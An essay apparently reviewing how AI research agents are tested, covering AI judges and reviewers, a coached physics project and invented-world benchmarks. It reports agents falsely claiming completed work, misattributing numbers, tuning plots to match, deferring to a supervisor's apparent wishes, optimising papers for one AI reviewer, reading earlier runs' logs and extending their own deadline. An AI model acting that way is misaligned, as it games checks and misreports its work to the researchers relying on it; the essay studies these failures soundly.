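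The judge was GPT-6 Astra, which graded every submission four times and counted a condition as met only if at least three gradings agreed. To test the judge, Lee and colleagues showed the scientists anonymous papers by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge agreed with all 41 points the scientists made about whether a paper had achieved its goal. It did worse on scientific quality and impact, where the checklists covered 75 percent of the scientists' criticisms and the judge agreed with 64 percent of those. Because no submission met every condition, the test could only show that the judge recognizes failed papers. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations have not been shown to recognize a good paper either, since both papers they rejected were bad.

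GPT-6 Astra was also judging its own work when it graded the top-ranked agent. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) had a judge based on another company's model regrade 30 of the submissions. This judge ranked the companies' agents in the same order, which is some reassurance, but it passed twice as many papers on integrity. The count of 114 failures therefore depends partly on the choice of judge.

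### Numbers from the wrong experiment

To find out how often integrity failures involved made-up data, Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 256 numerical claims from 18 of the submissions back to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but came from a different experiment, measure or run than the one the paper described. A minority had no source. The original judge had also almost never found outright cheating, such as results typed directly into the code or training on the test data.

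This suggests carelessness more often than fabrication, but a wrong number misleads readers who rely on it either way. The judge also found false claims of completed work in 68 of the 135 submissions.

Misattributed numbers are harder to detect than invented ones. A program that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the agent's files would accept 87 to 95 percent of the misattributed numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a stricter program that also checks whether the surrounding text points to the right source. Human readers confirmed 78 of the 85 claims it approved. But it approved only 23 percent of the claims it examined, and people would still have to check the rest, most of which were also correct.

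### Success under automated review

*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results for a Google system of the same name. The system uses Gemini 3.6 Flash, with Claude Opus 4.8 for writing code. The researchers gave it 107 problems, each based on a paper accepted at a leading machine learning conference. The system looks for weaknesses in the paper's method, generates ideas for fixing them, tests the ideas on the paper's benchmarks and keeps the best one. It then writes its own paper and revises it, running new experiments where reviews from an AI reviewer called ScholarPeer call for them. Each problem took two to three days and cost about $3,800.

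The system beat the published method on 86 of the 107 problems. The average improvement was 25 percent, but the median was 7.7 percent, so a few large gains account for much of the average. Some of the gain may be luck, because the system picks the idea with the best benchmark score and reports that score. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe another test, InnovationEval, in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. Little of the improvement remained after the testers corrected for this selection.

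ScholarPeer accepted 92 percent of the 86 papers, which is unsurprising because the system revises each paper until ScholarPeer gives it a high score or the allowed rounds run out. A second program, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which played no part in the revisions, accepted 62 papers. That is 72 percent of the papers and 58 percent of all 107 problems.

Forty-nine of the papers were based on work that the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning had singled out as especially strong. The first round of revisions raised the number of these that the Stanford program accepted from 24 to 36, so the additional experiments probably made the papers better, or at least more convincing. In the second round, ScholarPeer's acceptances rose from 39 to 46 but the Stanford program's fell from 36 to 34, so by then the system was apparently learning to satisfy ScholarPeer in particular.

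The Stanford program also grades leniently. Kirgis and colleagues found it the most lenient of the AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations. It recommended accepting early drafts of papers that the human experts later rejected. It gave the FARS papers an average score of 5.00, compared with 3.23 from people.

An AI reviewer can be as accurate as people overall but make different mistakes. Yamada and colleagues built one for the AI Scientist and tested it on ICLR papers from 2025. It accepted 83 percent of the papers that the conference had accepted, but also 52 percent of those the conference had rejected. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, one committee accepted 48 percent of the papers that the other had accepted and 17 percent of those the other had rejected. In both cases, the average of the accuracy on accepted papers and the accuracy on rejected papers is about 66 percent, but the AI reviewer's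 errors are mostly wrong acceptances, while the committee's are mostly wrong rejections.

This matters most when few papers are good. Suppose a system writes 100 papers, of which a conference would accept ten. A reviewer with the program's error rates would accept about 55, including 47 of the 90 bad ones. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) mentions a study in which 10 of 37 manuscripts by autonomous systems passed automated review, and people then found invented or unsupported claims among the accepted ones. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) warns that systems optimized to pass automated review will learn to imitate the look of rigorous work.

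The best evidence for ScientistTwo is therefore its human evaluation. Nine experienced reviewers compared 33 of its papers with accepted human-written papers on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means equal quality and higher scores favor ScientistTwo. The overall score was 3.0. The reviewers slightly preferred the human papers on method (2.9) and preferred ScientistTwo's on the range of comparisons and benchmarks (3.5). This is a strong result, but the human authors had to find a problem and a workable approach, while ScientistTwo started from a finished paper with working code.

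### Why the results diverge

Claude Opus 4.8 took part in three of these tests, with very different results.

| Test | Starting point | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nam and colleagues (with Gemini 3.6 Flash) | 107 published papers with code | Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 62 papers accepted |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Questions from 2 unpublished papers | The papers' authors | Both papers rejected |
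| Lee and colleagues | 15 follow-up directions, with the original papers, code and data | GPT-6 Astra, using the scientists' conditions | None passed the integrity check |

The tasks differ most in how easily an agent can tell whether it is making progress. ScientistTwo can run a benchmark after every change and discard whatever doesn't help. An agent asked whether personality traits are separable has to decide what evidence would answer the question, and it can't learn from a score that its dataset is too small. Agents have beaten human experts at several tasks with a fixed measure, such as training a small language model as fast as possible. About half of the directions in the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, such as finding where a theory of plasma behavior fails, have no such measure.

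Scaffolds may also explain some of the difference. ScientistTwo has separate agents for criticizing ideas, removing parts of a method to see which ones matter, and checking that the paper matches the code, while Kirgis and colleagues deliberately used general-purpose scaffolds. Nobody has tried ScientistTwo on their two questions, so the effect of its scaffold on open-ended work is unknown.

The graders also looked for different things. An AI reviewer mainly reads the paper, and language models write convincing papers. Lee and colleagues' judge compared the paper with the code and logs, where most of the faults were. In the shadow evaluations, the authors asked whether the work told them anything new about their question.

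Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports on a study of 900 agents in 35 laboratories. Their research was more rigorous than that of humans but introduced far fewer new concepts, and the agents still needed human guidance. The shortage of new concepts is consistent with the narrow range of ideas that models produced when testers asked them only for proposals. Whether such agents rank above or below people would therefore depend on how much weight graders give to rigor and to new concepts.

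Different rules for counting success make the results even harder to compare. A developer can report one accepted paper after any number of attempts, while Lee and colleagues require a single paper to meet every condition. Nobody knows how often people would pass that test. The ten scientists could help to find out by writing one of the follow-ups themselves and submitting it, with its logs, to the same judge.

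## Long supervision and different ways of teaching a model

People learn to do research over several years, usually from a supervisor who chooses their early questions and corrects their mistakes. A model that gets a single prompt has had no comparable preparation, and even the agents in the six-day shadow evaluations worked without a supervisor. They may therefore have failed because they weren't taught, and anyone who claims that models can't do novel research has to rule this out.

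### The case for guidance and the objection to it

Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, argues for guiding models over a long period in *Vibe physics*, an essay that Anthropic published in March 2026. First-year graduate students in theory in his department mostly take classes. In the second year they begin research with well-defined projects, often follow-ups to earlier studies, which the supervisor can check at every step. They choose their own direction only later. Developers of automated scientists have tried to go straight to this last stage, and Schwartz suspects that models may have to go through the earlier stages first.

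The objection is that with enough guidance, the result is the supervisor's work. A supervisor who picks the question, divides it into steps and rejects every wrong answer might get a correct paper out of a system that can only do algebra. This came up in February 2026 in First Proof, a challenge in which mathematicians set AI systems ten research problems with unpublished solutions. The rules barred human mathematical input, but some submissions seemed to come from week-long conversations with people. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, asked, "how do we judge how much is human and how much is AI?" (Scientific American, *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*).

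Doctoral students also get a lot of help, and universities still give them credit for their theses. But a student is supposed to need less help each year and eventually none. A model normally starts its next project with the same weights as before, so it loses what the supervisor taught it unless someone saves the lessons in notes or uses them for further training.

A tester can meet both concerns by separating teaching from testing. The supervisor helps as much as necessary on practice projects, and the model then works on a new problem alone. The supervisor may deserve credit for the model's ability, but the work on the new problem is the model's own. Most coached projects so far, including Schwartz's, consist only of the supervised part.

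### Vibe physics

Schwartz chose a problem he considered suitable for a second-year student. When electrons and positrons collide, they produce a spray of particles, and a number called the C-parameter describes its shape. At one value of this number, known as the Sudakov shoulder, the standard approximations give nonsense. The task was to correct the prediction there by resummation, which adds up the large terms that cause the trouble. The goal was clear, and Schwartz was confident he could do the calculation himself.

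He worked with Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, a scaffold that lets the model edit files and run programs. Under his own rules, he could type only text prompts. He could not edit files or paste in his own calculations, but he could paste in calculations by GPT or Gemini if those models had also received only text prompts.

Schwartz gave all the leading models a single prompt asking for the complete paper, including the derivation, numerical checks and a final plot, and all of them failed. He then had Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 draft plans and combine them, and Claude divided the combined plan into 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude saved a summary of each task in a file for later reference. It needed supervision from the start, when it reported that the first stage was complete after finishing 7 of the stage's 14 tasks. By the end of the third day it had finished 65 tasks and written a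 20-page draft with equations, plots and references.

The draft looked professional, but Schwartz found serious faults when he read it closely. Claude had adjusted parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the errors that made them differ. It had left one source of uncertainty out of a plot's uncertainty band because it seemed too large, then altered the curve to make it smoother. When he asked it to verify its formulas, it produced documents with coefficients that did not appear in the paper.

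The worst error was in the central formula, on which all the later results depended. Claude had copied part of it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz needed hours to confirm that this was the problem, but only two sentences to tell Claude that one part of the formula was wrong and that it had to derive a new function from first principles. Claude corrected the formula and recalculated the results.

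Schwartz also had to tell Claude which standard checks to run, and each one exposed more mistakes. Claude completed each check in about five minutes, while a student who didn't know how to do it might have taken two weeks. GPT and Gemini checked the calculations too, and GPT solved an integral that Claude had got wrong. In a few cases, all three models missed the same terms, and only Schwartz noticed.

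The project took two weeks and 110 drafts. Schwartz estimates that he would have needed three to five months alone, or one to two years with a second-year student. He estimates that he worked ten times faster, near the top of the range his other estimates imply (about 6 to 11). He published the paper in January 2026 as its only author because the preprint server does not accept language models as authors. He wrote in the acknowledgments that Claude had performed all the calculations.

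### What one coached project can show

The project is good evidence that a model can do the calculations for a new result under expert guidance. *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026), the resulting paper, gives the first complete treatment of the C-parameter near the shoulder using effective field theory. According to Schwartz, other physicists are already using the paper, and a follow-up project is comparing its predictions with experimental data. The failure of the single prompt was therefore poor evidence of what the model could do with help.

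However, the result was close to the supervisor's earlier work. The paper applies a general method that Schwartz had developed with Bhattacharya and Zhang, and gives a firmer foundation to a structure that Catani and Webber had identified in 1997. Schwartz chose the question and decided when each answer was good enough. His rules prohibited dictating formulas but still allowed him to tell Claude which one was wrong.

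Schwartz correctly concludes that there is a set of prompts that leads a model to a paper of this kind, but he chose many of them in response to particular errors, so nobody could have written the whole set in advance. A single project also gives no success rate. Schwartz says that most of his later attempts to use models on more ambitious problems fail.

In some other coached projects, people did more of the work. *AI Mathematician as a Partner in Advancing Mathematical Discovery* (2025) describes human checking of every step as indispensable to a proof in homogenization theory, a branch of mathematical analysis. In an algebraic geometry project mentioned in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), the AI solved special cases, people supplied the insight for going from these to the general case, and the AI completed the proof.

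### Instructions

The easiest way to teach a model is to write better instructions, and even a sentence or two may change what it studies. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) let agents choose their own questions within a broad area and carry out the studies. He developed the instructions over 13 runs. While the instructions named computer science as the field, GPT-6.1 Sol proposed mostly questions about computer systems, and in one run it chose to study caches. Fujimura then removed the field and added a sentence suggesting research on societal problems with open data. In the next run, 14 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 15 candidate questions were about societal problems, and it chose to study how chemicals in drinking water are monitored.

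The intended reader also seemed to affect which questions agents proposed. When the instructions named future autonomous research agents as the readers, Claude Opus 5.5 proposed mostly questions about language models and research practice (16 of 19 in one run). Agents also took ideas from instructions unrelated to the topic. In one run, 7 of 15 questions concerned storage, caching and similar matters, apparently because the instructions limited the agent's own storage and computing.

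These comparisons were not controlled, because Fujimura changed other parts of the instructions at the same time and usually made only one run with each version. But he then made five runs with fixed instructions, and all 77 candidate questions concerned society or the environment, so the effect on the questions' subject matter is probably real.

The evidence that the instructions improved the research is weaker. All five runs produced complete papers, but two AI reviewers gave them average novelty scores of only 3.0 and 2.2 out of 5. Four of the five papers also used the same kind of satellite data.

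*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* varied the instructions while keeping the task the same. An agent received the papers a human study had built on and a description of the topic at one of four levels of detail. Its ideas came closer to the human study at each step as the description became more detailed. Part of this is almost automatic, since a narrower topic leaves fewer other ideas to propose. A closer match is also not necessarily a better idea.

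### Worked examples and staged tasks

There is much less evidence on worked examples. Claude began the physics project by reviewing the earlier papers by Schwartz and his colleagues and by Catani and Webber, which served as examples of similar calculations. They may have helped, but the error in the central formula shows the risk that a model will copy a step that does not apply. Schwartz also gave Claude writing examples, but it still could not match his style.

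Students also learn from a series of problems that become gradually harder. Schwartz's 102 tasks instead divided one hard problem into steps. Practice on easier problems can help a model with fixed weights only if its notes or prompt contain what it learned. A simple test would be to give one copy of a model several solved problems of rising difficulty, with a supervisor's corrections, and give another copy the same amount of unrelated reading. Both would then attempt the same new problem.

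### Criticism, revision and lasting notes

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on the same ten machine learning topics with the same model in *AutoResearchClaw*. In their system, agents with different roles criticize each hypothesis and result. The system also repairs failed experiments, checks that every reported number comes from an experiment, and saves lessons from earlier runs. The researchers removed these components one at a time, ran each version three times on every topic, and kept the best paper. Papers received a score from 1 to 10, and 5 counted as acceptance.

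| Component removed | Topics completed, of 10 | Mean score | Papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5.62 | 3 |
| Criticism between agents | 10 | 4.25 | 1 |
| Repair of failed experiments | 6 | 4.83 | 1 |
| Lessons from earlier runs | 9 | 5.14 | 2 |
| Checks on reported numbers | 10 | 5.48 | 5 |

Removing criticism lowered the score most (*P* = 0.003). Without the checks (last row), more papers passed, but three of the five accepted papers contained numbers that no experiment had produced, so the scores should be interpreted with caution.

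In Fujimura's five runs, the agent sent its best candidate questions to a second model for criticism. The critic made 119 points, and the agent fully or partly adopted 89 of them. The criticism changed the comparisons or measurements in every study, but never the agent's choice of question. A reviewer model from another company then reran each study. In one study, scrambled data had produced effects as large as those from the real data, but the draft's abstract still presented the effect as a finding. The agent withdrew that claim after the review. Nobody graded the papers before and after these steps, so the size of the benefit is unknown. More revision is also not always better. In ScientistTwo, the second round mainly improved the assessment from the reviewer that had asked for the changes.

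Notes have a smaller measured effect. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, removing the lessons from earlier runs cost half a point and one completed topic, which could easily be chance. The system gives each lesson a weight

*w* = *s* × 2^(−*t*/30)

where *s* is the lesson's severity and *t* its age in days, so a lesson loses half its weight every 30 days. Liu and colleagues also tried other rates. With a half-life of 7 days, useful lessons disappeared too soon. When lessons never faded, contradictory advice had built up after about 15 runs. Notes can also help within one project, as they did in Schwartz's, where Claude worked better with results it could look up than with those it had to keep in its context.

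### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples or feedback. It is the method most like a student's education because it changes the model's weights, so its effects last beyond a single project. But changing the weights requires access to them, which makes fine-tuning hard to test.

OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) offers a rough comparison of successive versions of an unreleased model on the ten First Proof problems, although OpenAI was still training the model to reason more rigorously rather than fine-tuning it for a particular field. An early version solved two problems, and OpenAI estimates that later versions solved at least three more. But staff sometimes suggested strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts, and for some problems they chose the best of several proofs. Training, hints and repeated attempts may all have contributed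 to the gain.

Schwartz thinks models mainly lack taste, meaning a sense of which research directions are likely to be productive. Fine-tuning might supply some of it, since the judge that Bao and colleagues trained learned to predict scientists' preferences. That result doesn't show whether a model trained this way would also choose better projects for itself.

### Human feedback between stages

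*Agent Laboratory* (2025) compared papers that an AI system wrote with and without human feedback. In autonomous mode, agents received a research question and did everything else, from the literature review to the final report. In assisted mode, a researcher read the work after each stage and either approved it or gave the agents advice and had them repeat the stage. Outside reviewers gave the assisted papers an average of 4.38 out of 10, compared with 3.8 for the autonomous ones. Accepted papers at NeurIPS averaged 5.85.

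The autonomous average covers three models, but the assisted papers mostly used one of them, o1-mini. Compared with that model's own autonomous papers, the assisted ones scored 0.68 points higher on soundness and 0.45 higher on quality, on four-point scales. Scores for significance and contribution hardly differed (+0.05 and −0.07). Feedback between stages seems to have made the papers more reliable and better presented without making the findings more important. The evidence is thin because the study seems to have included only about four researchers, as the averages, which are all multiples of a quarter point, suggest. Half of the assisted papers were also on topics the researchers had chosen themselves. Many participants found it hard to get the agents to carry out their ideas.

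Liu and colleagues varied when they gave help on the same ten topics, using scripted expert advice at fixed stages. Every mode that included help at a given stage used the same advice there.

| Timing of help | Interventions | Papers completed, of 10 | Mean score of completed papers | Papers accepted, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0 | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Three main checkpoints | 3 | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
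| Before the experiments only | 3 | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| After the experiments only | 3 | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| Six important decisions | 6 | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Boundaries between phases | 8 | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Every stage | 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

Liu and colleagues report acceptance as a share of completed papers, which is 87.5 percent for the best mode. As a share of all ten topics, acceptance is 70 percent for that mode, compared with 20 percent without help.

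They conclude that a few well-placed interventions work better than constant supervision. One case makes the benefit of good timing plausible. Without help, the system compared eight ways of testing a statistical model, got zero for all of them and wrote a paper anyway. Help at the six decisions included advice to check that the methods gave different results, and the next paper contained a real comparison.

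The case against constant supervision is weaker. Help at every stage included the advice for the six important decisions, and most of the additional interventions only approved the work. It is hard to see why approvals would cause a two-point drop. With one run per topic, the difference between seven acceptances and five could easily be chance (*P* = 0.65 if the results are treated as separate groups), and even seven against two gives *P* = 0.07.

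More attempts can partly substitute for help. When Liu and colleagues ran the system three times on each topic without help and kept the best paper, the mean score was 5.62, higher than in every assisted mode except the one with six interventions. A fair test of guidance should therefore give the unassisted model the same number of attempts.

*PaperClaw* (2026) suggests that guidance mainly helps weak runs. A guided paper and a good autonomous one both scored 7.0, while an autonomous run that stalled before producing any results scored 3.0. But the comparison covers only a few papers, and the guided paper was on a different topic.

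### Scripts and logs

Scripted help lets researchers repeat an experiment with exactly the same advice, so a difference between two models can't come from one having a more attentive supervisor. But a script can't respond to an unexpected error. *Agon* (2026) makes this point about the experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which the advice arrived at predefined stages and no person followed the whole project. Schwartz could not have scripted his most valuable correction, because he had not expected the error.

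When a supervisor is free to respond, the testers need a log of every intervention. Fujimura's logs for the five final runs record 12 messages telling the agent to resume after it had reached a usage limit, two after other interruptions, five deliveries of a review and no research advice. This comes close to a test of a taught model working alone. However, a log that begins when the run starts omits the teaching. Here the teaching was in about 7,300 words of instructions, plus a 2,400-word procedure for choosing a question, which Fujimura had revised in response to earlier failures.

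Someone other than the agent should keep the log. In three of Fujimura's runs, the agent treated an old message as new and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds, so he took the times from separate records.

The log should also include any choice between attempts. OpenAI described its First Proof work as having "limited human supervision", but its staff suggested strategies, selected proofs, and asked the model to expand some proofs after experts had commented on them. The company acknowledged that the process was less clean than a controlled evaluation. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* raises the possibility that companies' results in the first round relied on undisclosed help from mathematicians. According to Harvard FAS, the organizers ran every query themselves in the second round, which removes this doubt.

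Some researchers summarize a system's independence as a single level. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes six levels, from an ordinary tool to a system that finds important problems and solves them without people. A single level leaves out too much in a case like Schwartz's, where Claude did all the calculations but had no part in choosing the question. *ZGCM-1* (2026) has contributors rate each task separately on a five-level scale and warns against applying a high rating on a narrow task to a whole category of work.

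### Supervisors who don't know the answer

A supervisor who knows the answer can reveal it without stating it. Suppose a calculation has five plausible results and the model picks one at random. Working alone, it is right one time in five. If the supervisor says "check again" after every wrong result and the model picks a different one each time, it will be right by the fifth attempt. Schwartz recommends asking a model repeatedly to check its work, but he noticed that under pressure Claude would eventually give the answer he seemed to want.

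One remedy is to use supervisors who know the field but not the answer. They can teach methods and demand proper checks, but their reactions can't reveal a result they don't know. Levent Alpöge's months of work with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis met this condition, since nobody knew a proof. He may still have contributed important ideas, and it would take a full log to tell whether he did.

Having the same person supervise a weaker model also helps show how much the supervisor contributes. In a hypothetical example, a strong model solves 5 percent of problems alone and 60 percent with a supervisor, while a weaker model solves none alone and 55 percent with the same supervisor. In that case, most of the success comes from the supervisor. If the weaker model reached only 10 percent with supervision, much more of the success would be due to the strong model. Schwartz believes that no set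 of prompts would have been enough three months before his project, but he did not repeat the project with an older model.

The tester can replace the weaker model with a student to see whether the AI makes better use of the same teaching. Schwartz's estimates suggest that a second-year student would have slowed him down and that Claude sped him up, but he did not also do the calculation with a student or alone. A supervisor can't repeat the same project, because the first attempt reveals the answer, so the tester needs several problems of similar difficulty and has to assign them at random. The tester also needs more than one supervisor, since any one of them may be unusually good at working with models.

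### Results at different amounts of help

A tester can also vary the amount of help and plot the results. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, used a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Each of their 19 tasks gave an agent the code behind one record and asked it to match the next. The agent received no hint, a sketch of the necessary change in simplified code, a description in words, a short paper about it, or a combination of these. Its score was the share of the human improvement that it recovered:

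score = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If the record fell from ten minutes to eight and the agent reached nine, it scored 50 percent. Agents based on models from early 2025 generally fell short of the next record even with detailed hints. Those models are out of date, but the design is still useful. A model that scores high without hints can find the improvement itself, while a model whose score rises only when the hints describe the solution can implement an idea but not find one itself.

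The amount of help a model receives is difficult to measure. The number of interventions is a poor measure, since three interventions in the experiment by Liu and colleagues led to either three or five accepted papers, depending on when the interventions were made. Word counts are no better, since Schwartz needed hours of work to produce the two sentences that corrected his central formula. The supervisor's hours are a better measure, although an hour from a leading expert may help far more than an hour from a beginner. Preparing hints in advance avoids much of this difficulty, but whoever writes them must already know the solution.

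## Tests with a known or invented answer

Testers who already know the answer to a problem can grade an attempt in minutes, compared with days for a shadow evaluation, or have a program grade it. This lets them run enough trials to measure a success rate. The main difficulty is keeping the answer from the model. Testers have tried to do this by inventing worlds with their own laws, using unpublished findings, and training models only on old texts.

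### Hidden rules

The simplest invented world has a single rule. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 followed a rule, and asked them to find it by proposing other triples and learning whether these fit. The rule was that the numbers increase, but only about 20 percent of people solved the task. Many proposed only triples that agreed with their first guess, such as 8, 10 and 12, so they never saw the guess fail.

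In late 2024, researchers gave 11 language models a similar task, which they called Numberwang. A model saw three lists of integers that followed a hidden rule, such as containing an odd number of odd numbers. It then proposed five lists at a time and learned which ones fit, for up to 19 rounds. Claude 3.6 Sonnet found four of the ten rules and OpenAI's o1-preview found three. The other nine models found one or none. Models often added exceptions to a failing hypothesis when they should have dropped it. In about a quarter of cases, mostly with smaller models, the output was not in the required format.

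Claude's 40 percent success rate is only loosely comparable to the 20 percent in Wason's experiment. Wason deliberately chose a misleading example and tested only one rule, which the Numberwang researchers rated the easiest of their ten. His experiment was probably also described in the models' training data. With ten trials, the 95 percent confidence interval for Claude's success rate is 12 to 74 percent. When the researchers played four rounds among themselves, they found the rule every time, in 2 to 11 turns, but they considered this too informal to serve as a human baseline.

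A Hugging Face benchmark based on Eleusis, a card game with a hidden rule, also measures when a model commits to an answer. All 12 models tested were overconfident. How readily a model guessed affected its score almost as much as its ability to find the rule.

### Sciences with altered laws

Some of the Numberwang rules were probably in the models' training data, so the researchers planned a follow-up with randomly generated physics. Its objects, properties and operations have nonsense names, and a model has to work out by experiment how they affect each other. Other groups have since built and tested worlds of this kind.

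*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes Albert, an agent from ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. It also describes five simulated sciences: physics, chemistry, ecology, genetics and a world of causal relationships. Each has three to six instruments and about five hidden rules, which differ from those on Earth. Albert uses copies of one language model in different roles. After a first exploration, one copy proposes hypotheses, another chooses which to test, and a third runs the experiment. They repeat this cycle until Albert submits a theory or 24 hours have passed.

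GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world and all but one of the causal relationships. Gemini 3.5 Flash found every causal relationship but only two of the chemistry rules. In ecology, physics and genetics, neither model found more than three of the five rules, and some rules were not found by any model. Scores had risen considerably within about six months.

The scoring was generous. Rowstron and Chadha ran each model three times in each world and counted only the best run, so a model that finds every rule in 30 percent of its runs has a 66 percent chance of a perfect score. They also did not deduct points for false rules, so a model that reports three real rules and two false ones scores as high as one that reports only the three real rules.

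In early runs, some agents looked through the logs of previous attempts, which were still on the machine. Rowstron and Chadha do not regard this as moral cheating, since old logs are relevant evidence, but it let agents search for earlier answers instead of making the discovery themselves. They now isolate each run from the others.

Because attempts were easy to grade, it was also possible to compare scaffolds. In a second test, Albert had to mix 40 simulated compounds into the best possible material using few experiments. Rowstron and Chadha made 50 attempts with each combination of four models and four versions of the scaffold, 800 in all. Letting the agent write code, keep notes on strategy, or do both helped surprisingly little. With code, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average but ran about 159 experiments per attempt, compared with 35 for GPT-5.4.

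In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) graded explanations as well as predictions. They simulated 22 worlds with strange physics, such as an attraction that periodically turns into repulsion, or invisible particles that pull on visible ones. An agent placed particles, observed how they moved, then submitted an explanation and a program to predict their motion. To pass, it needed a prediction error below 10 percent and a score of at least 0.9 out of 1 for the explanation, which another model graded against an expert's rubric.

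Claude Opus 4.7 passed in 26 percent of single attempts and solved half of the worlds at least once in five tries. It would have solved 78 percent of them at least once if they had all been equally hard for it. It mostly failed where the world had a hidden structure, such as extra dimensions. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions but passed less often (22 percent). Wiemann and colleagues think it tended to settle on a law early and adjust the numbers in it when it should have reconsidered the law.

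They also cite evidence that this habit is common. Ríos-García and colleagues read agents' reasoning in eight scientific fields and found that the agents ignored evidence in 68 percent of cases and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26 percent.

### A world without a task

DiscoverPhysics and ARIA's test both tell the model that there are laws to find. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put models in a simulated room with balls and boxes and told them only to explore freely and report what they learned. In 14 versions of the room, one law of physics was different. In one, heavier objects fell more slowly. A fifteenth version had normal physics. Twelve models explored every version three times, for up to 100 turns. GPT-6.1 Sol judged each report, which counted as a discovery only if it stated the altered law correctly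 and the model's own experiments supported its claims.

| Model | Law correct | Claims supported | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.0% | 97.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 7.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 38.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 19.0% | 0% |

None of the other seven models made a discovery either. In one version of the room, a constant force drove a red ball northward, but any push or throw suspended the force for a while. When the ball started moving by itself, GPT-6 Astra postponed its planned test and worked out the law by measuring how long the force stayed off. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued with its original plan after observing a similar restart.

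Claude Opus 5 identified the altered law almost as often as GPT-6 Astra, so the results don't show that only GPT-6 Astra can do this. The difference in discoveries comes entirely from the check of the evidence, which another OpenAI model performed. A second judge from a different company would show how much of the gap is real. A model that made no discoveries in its 42 runs could still have a true success rate of 7 percent, or higher because those runs covered only 14 laws.

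The standard for a correct law was also strict, given that nobody had told the models to look for one. In one case, GPT-6 Astra showed that the red balls it had tested attract each other, but its report failed because it did not establish how the attraction depends on distance or whether other red balls also attract each other. The judge also rejected 36 percent of reports from the room with normal physics, because they claimed a false anomaly or explained ordinary behavior without evidence.

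Yang and colleagues did not test people, so it is unclear whether 16.7 percent is a poor result. People might find the task easy, or they might give up sooner than the models, which mostly stopped before their turns ran out. GPT-6 Astra used about 40 turns whether the limit was 100 or 500.

Invented worlds also contain only what their designers put into them. The answer is always a short law that the available instruments can reveal. In real research, there may be no such law, or the instruments may be unable to reveal it. ARIA raises the further concern that if language models help build the worlds, the tests may unintentionally favor models.

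### The co-scientist and the unpublished mechanism

Real findings avoid this problem if they are still secret. The best-known case is Google's test of its AI co-scientist, which became public in February 2025. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, gave the system a question his team had already answered but not published. Certain pieces of DNA that exploit the viruses of bacteria occur in many bacterial species, and it was unclear how they spread between them. The team had found that these pieces of DNA use the tails of different viruses, which can attach to different bacteria. The co-scientist produced five hypotheses, one of which was this mechanism. Another was new to the team, who thought it worth investigating.

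Participants in the thread that Demski started disagreed about how impressive this was. The importance of having five hypotheses rather than one depends on how likely a single guess is to match. Five independent guesses include a match 41 percent of the time if each has a 10 percent chance, but only 0.5 percent of the time if each has a one-in-a-thousand chance. It also matters whether the system produced only five hypotheses, and one participant found the result impressive on the assumption that nobody had picked the five from a much longer list.

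A more serious problem is that the team had also given the system their own published work on a related finding. That work showed that these pieces of DNA take their tails from viruses, so the main step left was to propose that they could use the tails of different viruses to reach different bacteria. The participant who had found this work added that Google had chosen a problem known to have a satisfying solution, which is itself a clue. The same participant noticed a chart on which raters seemed to score the co-scientist barely higher than o1 alone, despite the co-scientist's elaborate scaffold.

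Human researchers also start from published papers, and combining known facts in a new way is a normal kind of discovery. This supports the claim that the system made a useful inference, but it doesn't show that the inference was difficult. Google could have tested the difficulty by giving the same question and papers to an ordinary chatbot and to several microbiologists who did not know the result. If most of them had proposed the same mechanism, the co-scientist's success would mean little.

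### Results newer than the training data

Testers can get many more cases by asking models to predict the results of papers published after the models were trained. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues) contains 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, taken from papers published after March 2025. Each question describes the setup and asks for the outcome as a choice between options, a short text or a number. The 15 models tested answered 14 to 26 percent of the questions correctly, and human experts answered about 20 percent correctly.

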